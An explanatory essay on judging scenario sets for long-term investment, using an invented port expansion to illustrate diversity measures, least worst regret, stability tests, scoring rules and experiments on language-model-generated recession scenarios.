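Unlike a threshold, a human reviewer can weigh reasons. For example, a reviewer asked whether shipping lines would buy into a terminal on the longer route could reply that lines already own terminals in many ports, which is enough to show that the step is possible. A reviewer who can't think of a reason for the purchase has shown much less, because the lines may have a reason that only they know. An explanation of how an event could happen is therefore more useful than an unexplained "no". A rejection is useful when the reviewer identifies what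 blocks the event, such as a treaty, a physical limit or an actor who would lose by it.

Ross and Ross's process includes a review of this kind. Before simulated stakeholders compare the German pathways, a screening step removes those with backsliding after improvement, a late rush to the target, or large sudden shifts without a credible explanation. The smooth pathways that remain are convenient inputs for an energy model, but the screening removes the future that someone who has invested in a hydrogen pipeline most needs to consider, in which Germany improves for ten years and then turns back.

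### How far apart the scenarios are

The scenarios in a set may be consistent and plausible but still too similar to one another. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, which Henrik Carlsen of the Stockholm Environment Institute wrote with four colleagues in 2016, describes two common failures, keeping every scenario close to business as usual and mixing cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. Their remedy, Scenario Diversity Analysis, starts from a given list of drivers and states and finds the sets whose scenarios differ from one another as much as possible by a mathematical measure.

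Carlsen (2024), in *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, applied the method to the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, the climate field's standard accounts of how society might develop by 2100. The table shows the distances he reports between pathways, where a small distance means that two pathways resemble each other.

| | 2: Middle of the road | 3: Regional rivalry | 4: Inequality | 5: Fossil-fuelled development |
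|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: Sustainability** | 3.7 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| **2: Middle of the road** | | 3.9 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| **3: Regional rivalry** | | | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| **4: Inequality** | | | | 4.8 |

A planner with time for only three of the five scenarios has ten possible trios to choose from. A sensible rule is to find the smallest distance between any two scenarios in each trio, then choose the trio where that distance is largest, which avoids near-copies. Three trios tie for the largest, at 3.9.

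| Trio | Distances | Smallest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 5.6, 3.9, 5.5 | 3.9 | 15.0 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 3.9, 4.6, 5.5 | 3.9 | 14.0 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 3.9, 3.9, 4.8 | 3.9 | 12.6 |

The sum of the distances breaks the tie in favour of pathways 1, 3 and 5. The tie may be partly due to rounding, as Carlsen gives the distances to one decimal place. The sum would be a poor rule on its own because two large distances can offset a small one. For instance, the distances between pathways 3, 4 and 5 sum to 14.0, although 3 and 4 are only 3.7 apart.

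Adding scenarios can cover more possibilities, but it can also add redundancy. The smallest distance between any two pathways is 3.7 in the best set of four, hardly worse than in the best set of three, but it falls to 2.2 when all five are included, because pathways 2 and 4 are so alike. In *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) found the same trade-off in six global scenario sets, whose diversity they rated as relatively good.

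Carlsen then gave the texts of the five pathways to ChatGPT 3.5, an early chatbot, and asked for a qualitative comparison, which took less than 15 minutes. The chatbot paired pathway 2 with 4 and 1 with 5, and judged 3 the least similar to the others. Carlsen concluded that it had performed relatively well. He is right about 2 and 4, which are by far the closest pair. Pathway 3 is also distant from the others, with distances that add up to 18.7.

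The other pair, pathways 1 and 5, is less convincing. The distance between them is 3.9, about the middle of the ten distances, and pathway 1 is slightly closer to pathway 2. Pathway 5 is also the most remote of all, with distances adding up to 18.8. The chatbot said the two were similar because both texts focus on sustainable development, though with different approaches. This is wrong, because pathway 5 is a future of rapid growth built on abundant fossil fuels and energy-intensive lifestyles. Both pathways do describe rich, well-educated societies, but an investor in a coal terminal who trusted the explanation would treat the best and worst futures for the business as similar.

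This was a single trial of a long-outdated model, so it is weak evidence of how a current model would do. The pathways are also among the best-known texts in climate research, and the chatbot had probably been trained on discussions of them, which would not be true of a company's own scenarios. Carlsen warns that such results are hard to trace or repeat. A planner who uses a model this way can at least check each reason it gives against the scenario texts, which takes a few minutes and would have exposed this error.

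### Why diversity is not enough for a decision

Diversity is how much the scenarios differ from one another, regardless of their use. Coverage is the share of futures relevant to a particular decision that the set represents. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) combines the two ideas. When a computer simulation has generated far more scenarios than anyone can use, one approach keeps those that differ most, and another keeps those that expose weaknesses in a proposed plan.

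The port's owner can build the whole expansion now, build it in stages, or not build. The table gives invented net values, in millions of dollars, for the three trade scenarios from the single prompt and for the scenario in which the main shipping route moves away.

| | Strong trade | Steady trade | Weak trade | Moved route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build fully** | 500 | 200 | −50 | −400 |
| **Build in stages** | 300 | 150 | 0 | −100 |
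| **Do not build** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Least worst regret is a common substitute for expected value that does not need probabilities. In each scenario, the owner works out every option's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best option in that scenario. The owner then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Strong trade | Steady trade | Weak trade | Worst of these three | Moved route | Worst of all four |
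|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build fully** | 0 | 0 | 50 | **50** | 400 | 400 |
| **Build in stages** | 200 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 100 | **200** |
| **Do not build** | 500 | 200 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

With the three trade scenarios, the rule selects full building, which never causes a regret above 50. Adding the moved route as a fourth scenario changes the selection to building in stages. If the owner had instead asked the model for thirty trade scenarios, all between "strong" and "weak", the rule would probably still have selected full building.

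Zachary (2016) gives the general reason in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*. He proves that if the decision is a quantity, such as how much capacity to build, and each scenario's cost curve is convex (bowl-shaped), two "extreme" scenarios settle the result. The others can change without affecting it as long as they do not become more extreme. The port has three options rather than a continuous range, but the pattern is the same, since the rule still selects stages when "strong trade" and "moved route" are the only scenarios. The owner should therefore put most effort into checking those two. If full building lost less than 200 million when the route moved, instead of 400 million, the rule would select full building again, so a figure supplied by a language model could decide the choice.

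Zachary studies how much electricity capacity Great Britain should buy several years ahead, a decision that relied on least worst regret when he wrote. He points out that the rule can also be illogical, because adding an option that it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose a consultant proposes that the port build a giant terminal, which would earn 900 million with strong trade and lose 1,000 million if the route moved. The rule would reject the terminal, since its worst regret is 1,000 million. But the terminal raises the best result under strong trade, so the worst regret of building in stages rises to 600 million, while that of full building stays at 400 million. The rule now selects full building instead of stages.

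*The Scenario Culture* (2019) calls the evidence for least worst regret weak and objects that the method does not distinguish likely scenarios from unlikely ones. In the port's table, if the three trade scenarios are equally likely, full building has the higher expected value until the probability of the moved route reaches about 18 per cent. An owner who thinks that probability is 3 per cent has a good argument for ignoring least worst regret, but can only make it once the moved route is in the table.

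The choice of scenarios does not always change the decision. In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) tested 4,611 pollution plans for an invented town that pollutes its lake. They used sets of 20 to 100 scenarios, spread over the possible futures in three different ways. Changing the spread usually changed a plan's robustness, which measures how well it does across a whole set, by more than 10 per cent, but rarely changed the ranking of the plans. This is encouraging for planners who are unsure how to sample possible futures. But every set varied the same five inputs between the same limits, so the study did not test the effect of omitting an input, as the port's three scenarios did.

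McPhail and colleagues also describe an earlier airport study by Kwakkel and others that is closer to the port's case. A fixed plan did better than one that adapts as demand changes when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but the adaptive plan did better when they covered a wider range.

### A driver nobody listed

All of these checks start from an existing list of drivers. Suppose the port's list contains trade volume, ship size, rival ports and labour, but not the shipping route. The "moved route" and "steady trade" scenarios can then have the same values for all four drivers, with trade growing at 2.5 per cent as planned and the others staying as the plan assumes. The distance between the scenarios would be zero, so a diversity check would discard one as a duplicate, although full building earns 200 million in one and loses 400 million in the other.

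Some methods aim for coverage directly, but they have the same limit. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* keeps the most consistent combinations and then finds the smallest group in which every state of every driver appears. For the port's small matrix, two scenarios are enough. In one, the strait is safe, the ships call and the lines own no stake, and in the other all three are reversed. An owner who reads only these two will expect the ships to come back when the strait reopens. The scenario in which they stay away is missing, even though the matrix contains all the drivers needed to build it. If nobody had listed the route at all, no selection rule could have added it.

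Looking for a plan's weaknesses gets a little closer, because it starts from the loss and works back to its causes. The port's owner could ask what would leave the new berths empty, and one answer might be that ships go elsewhere. But the search can still miss causes, because a simulation varies only what its builders included, and a person or a language model may not come up with every cause.

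## What the forecasting literature offers for judging scenario sets

Planners can check scenarios for consistency and diversity without assigning them probabilities. Engineers and fund managers often need probabilities, however, because they use a scenario set to approximate a full probability distribution. In stochastic programming, for example, each scenario might be one possible path of oil prices with a probability of 1 in 50, and a program picks the decision with the best average result across the set. Researchers in this field have developed exact measures of how well a small set approximates the full distribution.

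### Stability and bias

If the port's team asks a language model for scenarios fifty times, it may get fifty different sets. If the best decision changes from one set to the next, the owner's choice depends on which set the team happened to get. *Evaluation of scenario-generation methods for stochastic programming* (Kaut and Wallace, 2007) sets out minimal requirements for a scenario-generation method. *Stable optimisation-based scenario generation via game theoretic approach* (Bounitsis, Papageorgiou and Charitopoulos, 2023) gives the formulas for costs, and the table restates them for profits. F(x, S) is the expected profit of decision x if set S is right, x₁ and x₂ are the best decisions for sets S₁ and S₂, and T is the true distribution.

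| Test | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample stability | F(x₁, S₁) ≈ F(x₂, S₂) | Every set promises about the same profit |
| Out-of-sample stability | F(x₁, T) ≈ F(x₂, T) | The decisions would really earn about the same |
| Bias | max F(x, T) − F(x₁, T) | The profit lost by planning with the set instead of the truth |

In *Normalizing Flow-based Day-Ahead Wind Power Scenario Generation*, Cramer, Paeleke and colleagues (2022) ran the in-sample test on a wind farm that must promise its electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty for any shortfall. They compared four ways of generating scenarios for the next day. One drew past days at random, and the other three used the wind forecast in a Gaussian copula (a statistical formula linking the hours of the day) or in one of two neural networks, a W-GAN and a normalizing flow. For each method and each day of 2019, they solved the problem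 of how much to promise 50 times at each of five set sizes, from 3 to 50 scenarios, generating a new set each time. They also calculated what the farm would have earned from the actual wind if it had based its promises on sets of 100 scenarios.

| Method | Variation in promised profit, 3 scenarios (euros) | Variation, 50 scenarios (euros) | Profit lost compared with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
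| Random past days | 6,735 | 1,404 | 81.5% |
| Gaussian copula | 3,534 | 787 | 16.6% |
| W-GAN | 2,441 | 593 | 23.0% |
| Normalizing flow | 1,726 | 417 | 10.9% |

The variation is the standard deviation across the 50 sets, averaged over the year. Increasing the set size from 3 scenarios to 50 cut this variation to about a quarter for every method. The choice of method mattered more, since the farm earned more with three scenarios from the normalizing flow than with any number from the other methods. With small sets, the expected profit also tended to be higher than what the farm earned. Workshops that produce three to five scenarios risk the same overestimate, because a plan tuned to a few futures will look better in those futures than in practice.

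The W-GAN was more stable than the copula but earned less. On the example days that Cramer and colleagues show, its scenarios clustered around the day's average and missed the rise and fall of the wind. A method can be stable while making the same mistake every time, so stability alone doesn't show that its scenarios are good.

A language model could fail in the same way. Suppose it answers the port's single prompt with strong, steady and weak trade all fifty times. With equal weights, building fully is worth an average of 217 million dollars each time and building in stages is worth 150 million, so the owner always builds fully. If the main shipping route really has a 30 per cent chance of moving away, building fully is worth only 32 million and building in stages is worth 75 million. The model passes both stability tests despite a bias of 43 million. *Quality measures for scenario trees*,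 a set of course notes, explains that a small error implies stability, but not the reverse. Stability tests are therefore more useful for rejecting a method than for showing that it can be trusted.

Some methods return nearly the same set on every run, which makes the usual in-sample test meaningless. Zhang, Wallace and colleagues (2020) had this problem when choosing routes through Los Angeles traffic in *On scenario construction for stochastic shortest path problems in real road networks*. They instead compared sets with up to four scenarios fewer or more than the original size, and tested the best route from each set against all the other sets. To keep results within 1 per cent of one another, their method needed about a sixth to a tenth as many scenarios as random sampling. A planner who sets a language model's randomness to zero could adapt this test by asking for four, five and six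 scenarios, or by rewording the prompt.

Estimates of expected value are also easier to stabilize than estimates of large losses, which usually matter most to a thirty-year investor. *A two-stage stochastic programming framework for oil and gas exploration well portfolio* (2026) tested an investment portfolio with ten independent scenario sets at each of four sizes, from 50 to 500 scenarios. Estimates were more stable with larger sets, especially for expected value, but the paper concludes that the risk of large losses still needs a separate check on new scenarios.

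### Wasserstein distance

Instead of comparing decisions, a planner can compare the set with the distribution directly. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, if probability were earth and somebody had to cart it from one place to the other. In its simplest form:

d(P, Q) = min Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼ · |xᵢ − yⱼ|

The xᵢ are the scenarios in P, the yⱼ are those in Q, and πᵢⱼ is the probability moved from xᵢ to yⱼ. For each scenario in either set, the πᵢⱼ that involve it add up to its probability. For example, if P contains yearly trade growth of 0, 2 and 4 per cent and Q contains 1.5, 2 and 2.5 per cent, with equal probabilities within each set, the plan with the smallest average move takes 0 to 1.5 and 4 to 2.5 and leaves 2 where it is. The distance is then (1.5 + 0 + 1.5) / 3 = 1 percentage point.

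This distance is useful because, under mild conditions, it sets an upper bound on the difference between the best results attainable under the two distributions, as Cabral and da Costa (2018) explain in *Nested distance for stagewise-independent processes*. The bound covers decisions with one later chance to adjust. A port that builds in several stages needs the nested distance, which also accounts for when information reaches the owner. Two sets can contain the same traffic paths, but if the paths separate in 2030 in one set and in 2045 in the other, the owner learns in time to cancel a berth only in the first.

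A few scenarios may approximate a larger set poorly, however carefully they are chosen. *Scenario Reduction Revisited* (Rujeerapaiboon, Schindler and colleagues, 2017) proves a worst-case result for a version of the distance that uses squared lengths. On a scale where keeping one scenario leaves a distance of 1, keeping the best m of n scenarios can leave a distance of √((n − m)/(n − 1)). Reducing 1,000 scenarios to four can thus leave a distance of 0.998. The paper also gives evidence that such cases are typical when there are many uncertain quantities.

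That result is less damaging to scenario planning than it sounds, because it counts every driver equally and most drivers hardly affect a given decision. *Boiling Down Uncertainty* (2026) searches for small scenario sets that lead to good decisions. In its experiments, nearly identical sets could produce different decisions. On a delivery-routing problem, however, three methods found sets whose scenarios differed by 7 to 12 per cent of the data's range, and the resulting decisions cost exactly the same, so a large distance between sets need not matter.

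### Scoring a set after the event

Once an outcome arrives, a scoring rule can grade the forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For a quantity such as trade growth, the most popular rule in meteorology is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For N equally weighted scenarios x₁ to x_N and an outcome y, it is:

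CRPS = (1/N) Σₖ |xₖ − y| − (1/(2N²)) Σₖ Σₗ |xₖ − xₗ|

The score is the mean distance from the scenarios to the outcome, minus half the mean distance between scenarios, counting each scenario's zero distance to itself. Lower scores are better. Without the subtraction, forecasters would do best by putting every scenario on their middle guess.

| Scenario set | Score if growth is 2% | Score if growth is 3.5% |
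|---|---|---|
| Wide: 0, 2, 4 | 1.33 − 0.89 = 0.44 | 1.83 − 0.89 = 0.94 |
| Narrow: 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.33 − 0.22 = 0.11 | 1.50 − 0.22 = 1.28 |

The narrow set scores better if growth ends between 1 and 3 per cent, and the wide set scores better otherwise. In the table, each scores better once, by 0.33. Growth of 2 per cent would not prove that the narrow set was better, since someone who thought 3.5 per cent just as likely would have been right to expect the two sets to score equally on average. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore compare forecasters by their average scores over many cases. However much data there is, different proper scoring rules can still rank two imperfect forecasters differently, so planners should choose a rule that suits the decision.

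The choice of formula also depends on what the scenarios are for. Ferro showed that the usual CRPS is unfair to scenarios that are random draws from a forecaster's distribution, and that an adjusted version, which averages only over pairs of different scenarios, is fair. If growth is 2 per cent, the adjusted version gives both sets a score of 0, so the narrow set loses its advantage. The scoring program scoringrules uses the unadjusted version by default because, according to its documentation page *Ensemble forecasts*, decision makers have only the scenarios in front of them. That reasoning fits the port, whose owner will never see an underlying distribution. The adjustment also assumes random draws, and three scenarios that a planner picks for contrast are not random draws.

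Scenarios usually describe several quantities at once, and scoring each separately can hide a serious fault. In one set, for example, trade and port fees might both grow by 1 per cent a year or both by 3 per cent, while in another, whenever one grows by 3, the other grows by 1. Taken separately, trade growth and fee growth look identical in the two sets, but the port's income varies far more in the first. The energy score detects this difference by replacing the differences in the CRPS with straight-line distances between points. If trade and fees both turn out to grow by 3 per cent, the first set scores 0.71 and the second 1.29, where lower is better.

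In practice the energy score is less sensitive to such links than this example suggests. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) reports evidence that this score reacts too strongly to errors in single quantities, and describes the variogram score as an alternative more sensitive to how quantities move together. However, a wrong forecast can sometimes have the same expected variogram score as the true one.

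Forecasters use rank histograms to count where outcomes fall among the scenarios over many cases. With three scenarios sorted by value, an outcome can fall below all of them, in one of the two gaps, or above all of them. If the outcome behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the scenarios, these four positions come up equally often. Too many outcomes at both ends usually mean that the scenarios are too close together.

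Hamill warns in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that unreliable forecasts can produce a flat histogram, and that an excess at both ends can have causes other than scenarios that are too narrow. For example, a method might produce three scenarios for each port, with the outcome always falling below all three for African ports, between the lower two for Asian ports, between the upper two for European ports and above all three for American ports. With equal numbers of ports on each continent, the histogram would be flat because the four errors would balance out.

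The histogram test also conflicts with what scenario planners want. Three scenarios that pass it leave the outcome outside their range half the time, because two of the four equally likely positions are outside. Three scenarios spread widely enough to enclose nearly every outcome would fail the test, though a planner would probably prefer them.

### The dispute over probabilities

Under the approach taught at Oxford's business school, the port's scenarios should not have probabilities. Ramirez and colleagues, two of whom run its scenario programmes, write that "a good scenario is plausible, not probable", and that nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. On this view, anyone who scores a scenario set misunderstands its purpose. Scoring Wack's six scenarios of 1972 with equal weights, for example, would mean treating them as a 50 per cent forecast of an oil disruption, although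 he meant to discredit the three without one.

Decision analysts, who advise on choices by weighing payoffs by their probabilities, reply that the owner's choice implies weights anyway. With the port's invented payoffs and the three trade scenarios equally likely, building in full has the highest expected value if the probability of the moved route is below 18 per cent, building in stages if it is between 18 and 60 per cent, and not building if it is above 60 per cent. An owner who builds in stages to maximise expected profit is therefore acting as if the probability were between 18 and 60 per cent, even if nobody has said so. Decision analysts argue that it would be better to state the number and let colleagues dispute it.

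Least worst regret involves no such average, as the owner could point out, but it can lead to inconsistent choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that anyone whose choices meet a few conditions of consistency acts as if maximising an average under some set of probabilities. Least worst regret breaks one of these conditions, so adding a giant terminal to the options could change the choice between building in full and building in stages, even though the rule rejects the giant terminal.

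Savage's theorem doesn't fully answer the Oxford planners, because it assumes a complete list of possible outcomes, which people lack under deep uncertainty. Nor is a weight inferred from a choice evidence about the world. Two owners with the same information could make choices that imply 10 and 40 per cent, and neither could show the other to be wrong. The Oxford planners have the better case while people are still looking for scenarios, since asking for probabilities early may lead them to drop an unlikely but ruinous one. Once the options and scenarios have been chosen, the decision analysts' case is stronger, because choosing between the options depends on how seriously the owner takes each scenario. In the port's case, a wide range of probabilities leads to the same choice, so the owner can often settle the matter by asking whether 18 per cent seems too high or too low.

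The dispute determines which measures a planner can use.

| Measure | If scenarios carry probabilities | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Compare expected profits across sets | Check whether new sets lead to the same plan |
| Bias | Usable with a reference distribution | No meaning; regret within the set remains |
| Wasserstein distance | Usable with a reference distribution | No meaning; distances between scenarios still measure diversity |
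| Scoring rules | Usable over many cases | No meaning, unless planners attach probabilities to particular events |
| Rank histogram | Usable if scenarios are random draws | No meaning |

### One outcome in thirty years

Even if the port accepts probabilities, it will have only one outcome to check them against, in 2056. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) point out that a proper scoring rule favours the true distribution only on average, so a few outcomes may fail to expose a bad forecast. They tested five common rules on 19 kinds of forecasting error, using artificial data whose true distribution they knew. Under realistic conditions, the rules often failed to distinguish the true distribution from seriously flawed forecasts. More trials make flaws easier to detect.

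Suppose, for the two growth sets, that growth is 2 per cent in 60 per cent of comparable cases and 3.5 per cent in the rest. The narrow set is then better by only 0.07 on average. A planner would need about 150 independent cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the cases were consecutive thirty-year periods, collecting them would take 4,500 years.

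Planners can shorten the wait by scoring milestones. Starting from 1 million containers in 2026, the strong, steady and weak trade scenarios imply about 1.22, 1.13 and 1.03 million in 2031. A single recession could account for that difference. The moved-route scenario matches steady trade until the attacks begin in 2031, so milestones can't distinguish the two before then. If 2031 passes without attacks, the date was wrong, but the mechanism may still be right, as when Shell's planners misjudged the timing of the oil shock. Milestones are most useful to an owner who builds in stages and can still act on the results.

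Another substitute is to score one method on many related questions. Forecasting tournaments such as Metaculus grade people this way, and researchers can do the same for language models. The port's team could have a model write five-year scenarios for 150 ports, but a world recession would affect all of them at once. If the correlation between any two ports' results is 0.2, the 150 cases carry about as much information as five independent ones. Hamill gives the same warning for rank histograms, whose cases must be far enough apart in time and space to be independent. Skill at five-year scenarios may also be a poor guide to skill at thirty-year ones.

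The third substitute replaces the unknown truth with a reference distribution. Bounitsis and colleagues describe using a very large scenario set for this purpose, if an unbiased method generated it, and Zhang and colleagues treated 102 days of recorded traffic as the truth. A port could use the history of thirty-year trade growth in many countries. However, if that history contains no case of a main shipping route moving away, a set that includes such a scenario will score worse than one that leaves it out, even though it is the scenario the owner most needs.

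Cross-testing needs no reference. It takes the best decision from each scenario set and evaluates it on all the others, and the course notes recommend it when nobody can approximate the truth. Suppose a second team, perhaps using a different language model, adds the moved route to the port's three trade scenarios and weights all four equally. Full building is worth 217 million on the first team's set but only 62.5 million on the second's, where building in stages is worth 87.5 million. Neither team knows which set is closer to the truth, but the owner now knows that the choice depends on the moved route and can ask the shipping lines about it.

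## Controlled experiments on what models write

A second team's scenario set is a useful check on the first team's only if the two teams' models write different scenarios. Researchers can study this without waiting to see how the future turns out. They give models the same task hundreds of times, change one part of the instructions and compare the results.

### Recessions for seven economies

*LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025, revised 2026) reports a controlled experiment on recession scenarios of the kind banks use in stress tests. The scenarios describe the G7 countries in the last quarter of 2027.

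In each request, Soleimani gave a model the International Monetary Fund's projections for one country and one of 30 prompts, each about a type of crisis, such as a cyberattack, a commodity price crash or a currency crisis in emerging markets. The model returned figures for economic growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate, with a written explanation and a list of exposed industries. Soleimani also varied the background material, giving the model profiles of similar countries, recent headlines, both or neither. Seven countries, 30 prompts and four background settings make 840 scenarios per run.

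OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, released in 2026, did the task twice with identical prompts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model released in 2024, did it once. GPT-5.6-luna ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the results may not hold for a model that works through the economics before answering.

### A gate that rejects almost nothing

A program screened every scenario and rejected any with growth above 10 or below −10 per cent, growth less than half a point below the projection, inflation above 20 per cent, or interest rates above 15 or below −1 per cent. It also rejected scenarios that combined a deep recession with falling inflation and rising interest rates, unless the explanation gave a credible reason. A second stage scored each scenario out of five for coherence and substance, with a pass mark of 2.5.

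The gate accepted 838 of GPT's 840 scenarios and 744 of Llama's, so it rejected more from the weaker model. GPT's growth figures were between 1.5 and 7.5 points below the projections, usually well within the gate's limits. By contrast, the checks described earlier removed most of the emissions scenarios. Soleimani calls the gate a guardrail rather than a filter, and declines to call the accepted scenarios plausible because no economist had judged them.

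Two simpler checks were more informative. One tested whether each figure matched the model's stated change from the projection. For example, the IMF projected growth of 1.9 per cent for Canada, and GPT wrote a scenario with growth of −3.8 per cent and correctly stated the change as −5.7 points. GPT's stated changes matched its figures in every scenario. In 90 per cent of Llama's accepted scenarios, at least one stated change differed by more than half a point from the change implied by the figures.

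Llama's explanations read normally, so a reader would not notice these errors. A program can find the errors in seconds if the instructions require the model to give both the level and the change.

### Severity comes from the instructions

The other check measured how much the growth figures varied. Each prompt gave a severity band, a range for how many points growth should fall below the projection. Eight prompts described a contained crisis, 17 a severe one and five a systemic one. The prompts also told the models not to settle on the middle of the range.

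| Severity | Width of the band | GPT: average shortfall | GPT: standard deviation | Llama: average shortfall | Llama: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 2 points | 1.98 | 0.25 | 2.84 | 1.76 |
| Severe | 4 points | 3.99 | 0.49 | 3.96 | 1.99 |
| Systemic | 5 points | 6.32 | 0.58 | 5.43 | 2.91 |

GPT's averages were all within 0.2 points of the middle of the "severe" band. The standard deviation of its figures was 0.49 points, less than half the roughly 1.15 points that an even spread across the band would have produced. Llama's figures varied four to seven times as much as GPT's, but much of that variation arose because Llama did not stay consistent with its own baseline.

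Soleimani then removed the bands and ran GPT again. The average shortfall dropped from 3.85 points to 2.20, and the standard deviation dropped from 1.48 to 0.63. GPT labelled 95 per cent of these scenarios "severe" and none "contained". So 30 different crises, including a systemic credit crunch and a disruption to trade, led to roughly the same shallow recession. Soleimani had no outside standard for judging whether this recession or the ones generated with the bands are more realistic.

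American and European bank supervisors also set the depth of the recession and leave banks to work out the consequences. But readers may mistake a prescribed number for the model's finding. In the port's regret table, the choice depended on how much full building loses if the shipping route moves, so whoever sets the range for that loss effectively makes the choice. If the team tells a model that the loss should be between 300 and 500 million dollars, it will probably give about 400 million, and least worst regret will select building in stages. With a range of 50 to 250 million, it will probably give about 150 million, and the rule will select full building.

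The ten scenarios with the largest losses all came from the prompt about emerging markets. If Soleimani had left out that prompt, the worst cases would have looked milder, even though the models and the world were the same.

### Countries that differ only in their projections

GPT's average shortfall varied by country and was 4.10 points for the United States and 3.51 for Italy. Soleimani attributes most of the variation between countries to the IMF's projections, which alone explained 84 per cent of the variation between the seven averages. A model that wrote the same recession for every country would produce a larger shortfall wherever the projection was higher.

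This explanation fits Llama well. Its shortfall rose by 1.15 points for each extra point of projected growth, and it would have risen by 1 point if Llama had given every country the same recession. The differences between countries almost vanished when Soleimani used the changes that Llama had stated instead of subtracting the projections from Llama's figures. GPT's shortfall rose by only 0.35 points, so GPT was closer to applying the same shortfall everywhere, as the bands required. Neither pattern suggests that the models considered Germany's dependence on exports or Italy's public debt.

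An investor comparing ports in several countries could easily mistake these differences for local knowledge. A simple test is to plot each scenario's shortfall against the official projection it started from.

### Frightening stories with mild numbers

A scenario's explanation should match its figures. To test this, Soleimani used a text classifier to rate each explanation from normal to crisis. If more severe explanations always came with lower growth, the correlation between severity and growth would be close to −1. It was −0.12 in GPT's first run, −0.11 in its second and −0.06 for Llama. Removing the severity bands did not strengthen the correlation, which was then 0.01.

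The bands partly hide the relationship because they leave little variation in growth within each severity level. After a statistical correction for this, the correlation among GPT's contained scenarios was −0.85 in the first run and −0.65 in the second. The severe and systemic scenarios, which make up 73 per cent of the total, still showed no reliable link.

The classifier is the weak part of this test because nobody had checked its ratings against economists' judgements and it didn't classify any scenario as normal. Random errors in the ratings would push the correlation towards zero, so the true link could be stronger than the measured one. The result is still a good reason to review the numbers separately from the story, since a committee usually discusses the story while the number goes into the capital plan.

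### Why the loss multiples say little

Soleimani also converted the scenarios into losses on two portfolios. The main one holds 60 per cent American shares, 30 per cent US Treasury bonds and 10 per cent gold. The program subtracts the baseline from each scenario's growth, inflation and interest rate, then converts the differences into shifts in three market factors roughly representing shares, gold and bonds. It then simulates 20,000 paths of daily returns over 63 trading days, about three months, and calculates the value at risk, the loss that only 5 per cent of the paths exceed. Soleimani reports this as a multiple of the portfolio's ordinary value at risk.

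The conversion assumes that shares fall by 3.5 per cent for each point of growth shortfall, a figure Soleimani set by hand, so GPT's average recession lowers shares by about 13.5 per cent. Under this assumption, the multiple averaged over both portfolios is 4.1. It is 3.5 if shares fall by 2 per cent per point and 4.6 if they fall by 5 per cent. Soleimani tried to estimate the fall per point from 43 quarters of American data, but the relationship had the wrong sign, and the range of uncertainty excluded all three assumed values.

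The multiple also depends on what counts as an ordinary loss. For the main portfolio, the simulated loss was about 19 per cent.

| Benchmark | Ordinary value at risk | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of past returns, resampled | 4.9% | 3.94 |
| EWMA, which gives recent days more weight | 7.6% | 2.55 |
| GARCH, which models volatile periods that persist | 7.9% | 2.43 |

The multiple against the first benchmark is 2.72 even if the recession has no effect on average returns, because the program always mixes in volatility from past crises, partly in response to the classifier, which never rated a story as normal. The simulated losses also have thinner tails than real ones. Losses beyond the value at risk averaged 1.15 times that threshold in the simulations and 1.86 times in the historical data. An investor worried about rare catastrophes would learn little about them from these multiples.

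Soleimani found that country profiles and headlines had almost no effect on losses. This does not show that background documents are useless, because text other than the growth, inflation and interest rate figures could affect losses only through a part of the calculation that contributed less than 0.6 per cent of them. Headlines had a small effect when GPT was free to choose the depth of the recession.

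The averages were very repeatable. GPT's two runs shared only 54 per cent of their growth figures and 57 per cent of their titles, but their average multiples were 4.058 and 4.064. Results like these do well on stability tests, but they do not show whether the averages are biased. A bank that reruns the whole set can rely on getting nearly the same average, but cannot expect to get a particular scenario again.

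### From one quarter to thirty years

There is no obvious reason why models that settle on the middle of a band, produce contradictory arithmetic or write stories that don't match their figures in scenarios for 2027 would stop doing so in scenarios for 2056. However, nobody has repeated the experiment at that horizon, and errors may be harder to spot because there are fewer official projections to check against.

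The loss multiples do not apply to a port, because in the simulation the effect on returns halves every 34 trading days, whereas a port earns its money over about 7,500. Over such a period, slightly lower growth every year can also do more damage than a single recession. If the port's trade grows at 2.5 per cent a year, it handles about 2.1 million containers in 2056. If growth is 3.85 points lower in one year, as in GPT's average recession, and trade never catches up, it handles about 2.0 million. If growth is half a point lower every year, it handles 1.8 million. Half a point is the mildest shortfall that Soleimani's gate accepted. Planners who copy severity bands from banking would therefore ask for the wrong kind of adverse scenario.

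Models may also fail to distinguish near dates from distant ones. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) compared scenarios from three older models, using prompts such as "Write a future scenario on ecology in Europe in 2030" and the same for 2040 and 2050. None of the models differentiated properly between the dates. Newer models may do better, which a team can easily check by asking for the same scenario in 2036 and 2056 and seeing whether anything besides the year changes.

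### The same answer from different models

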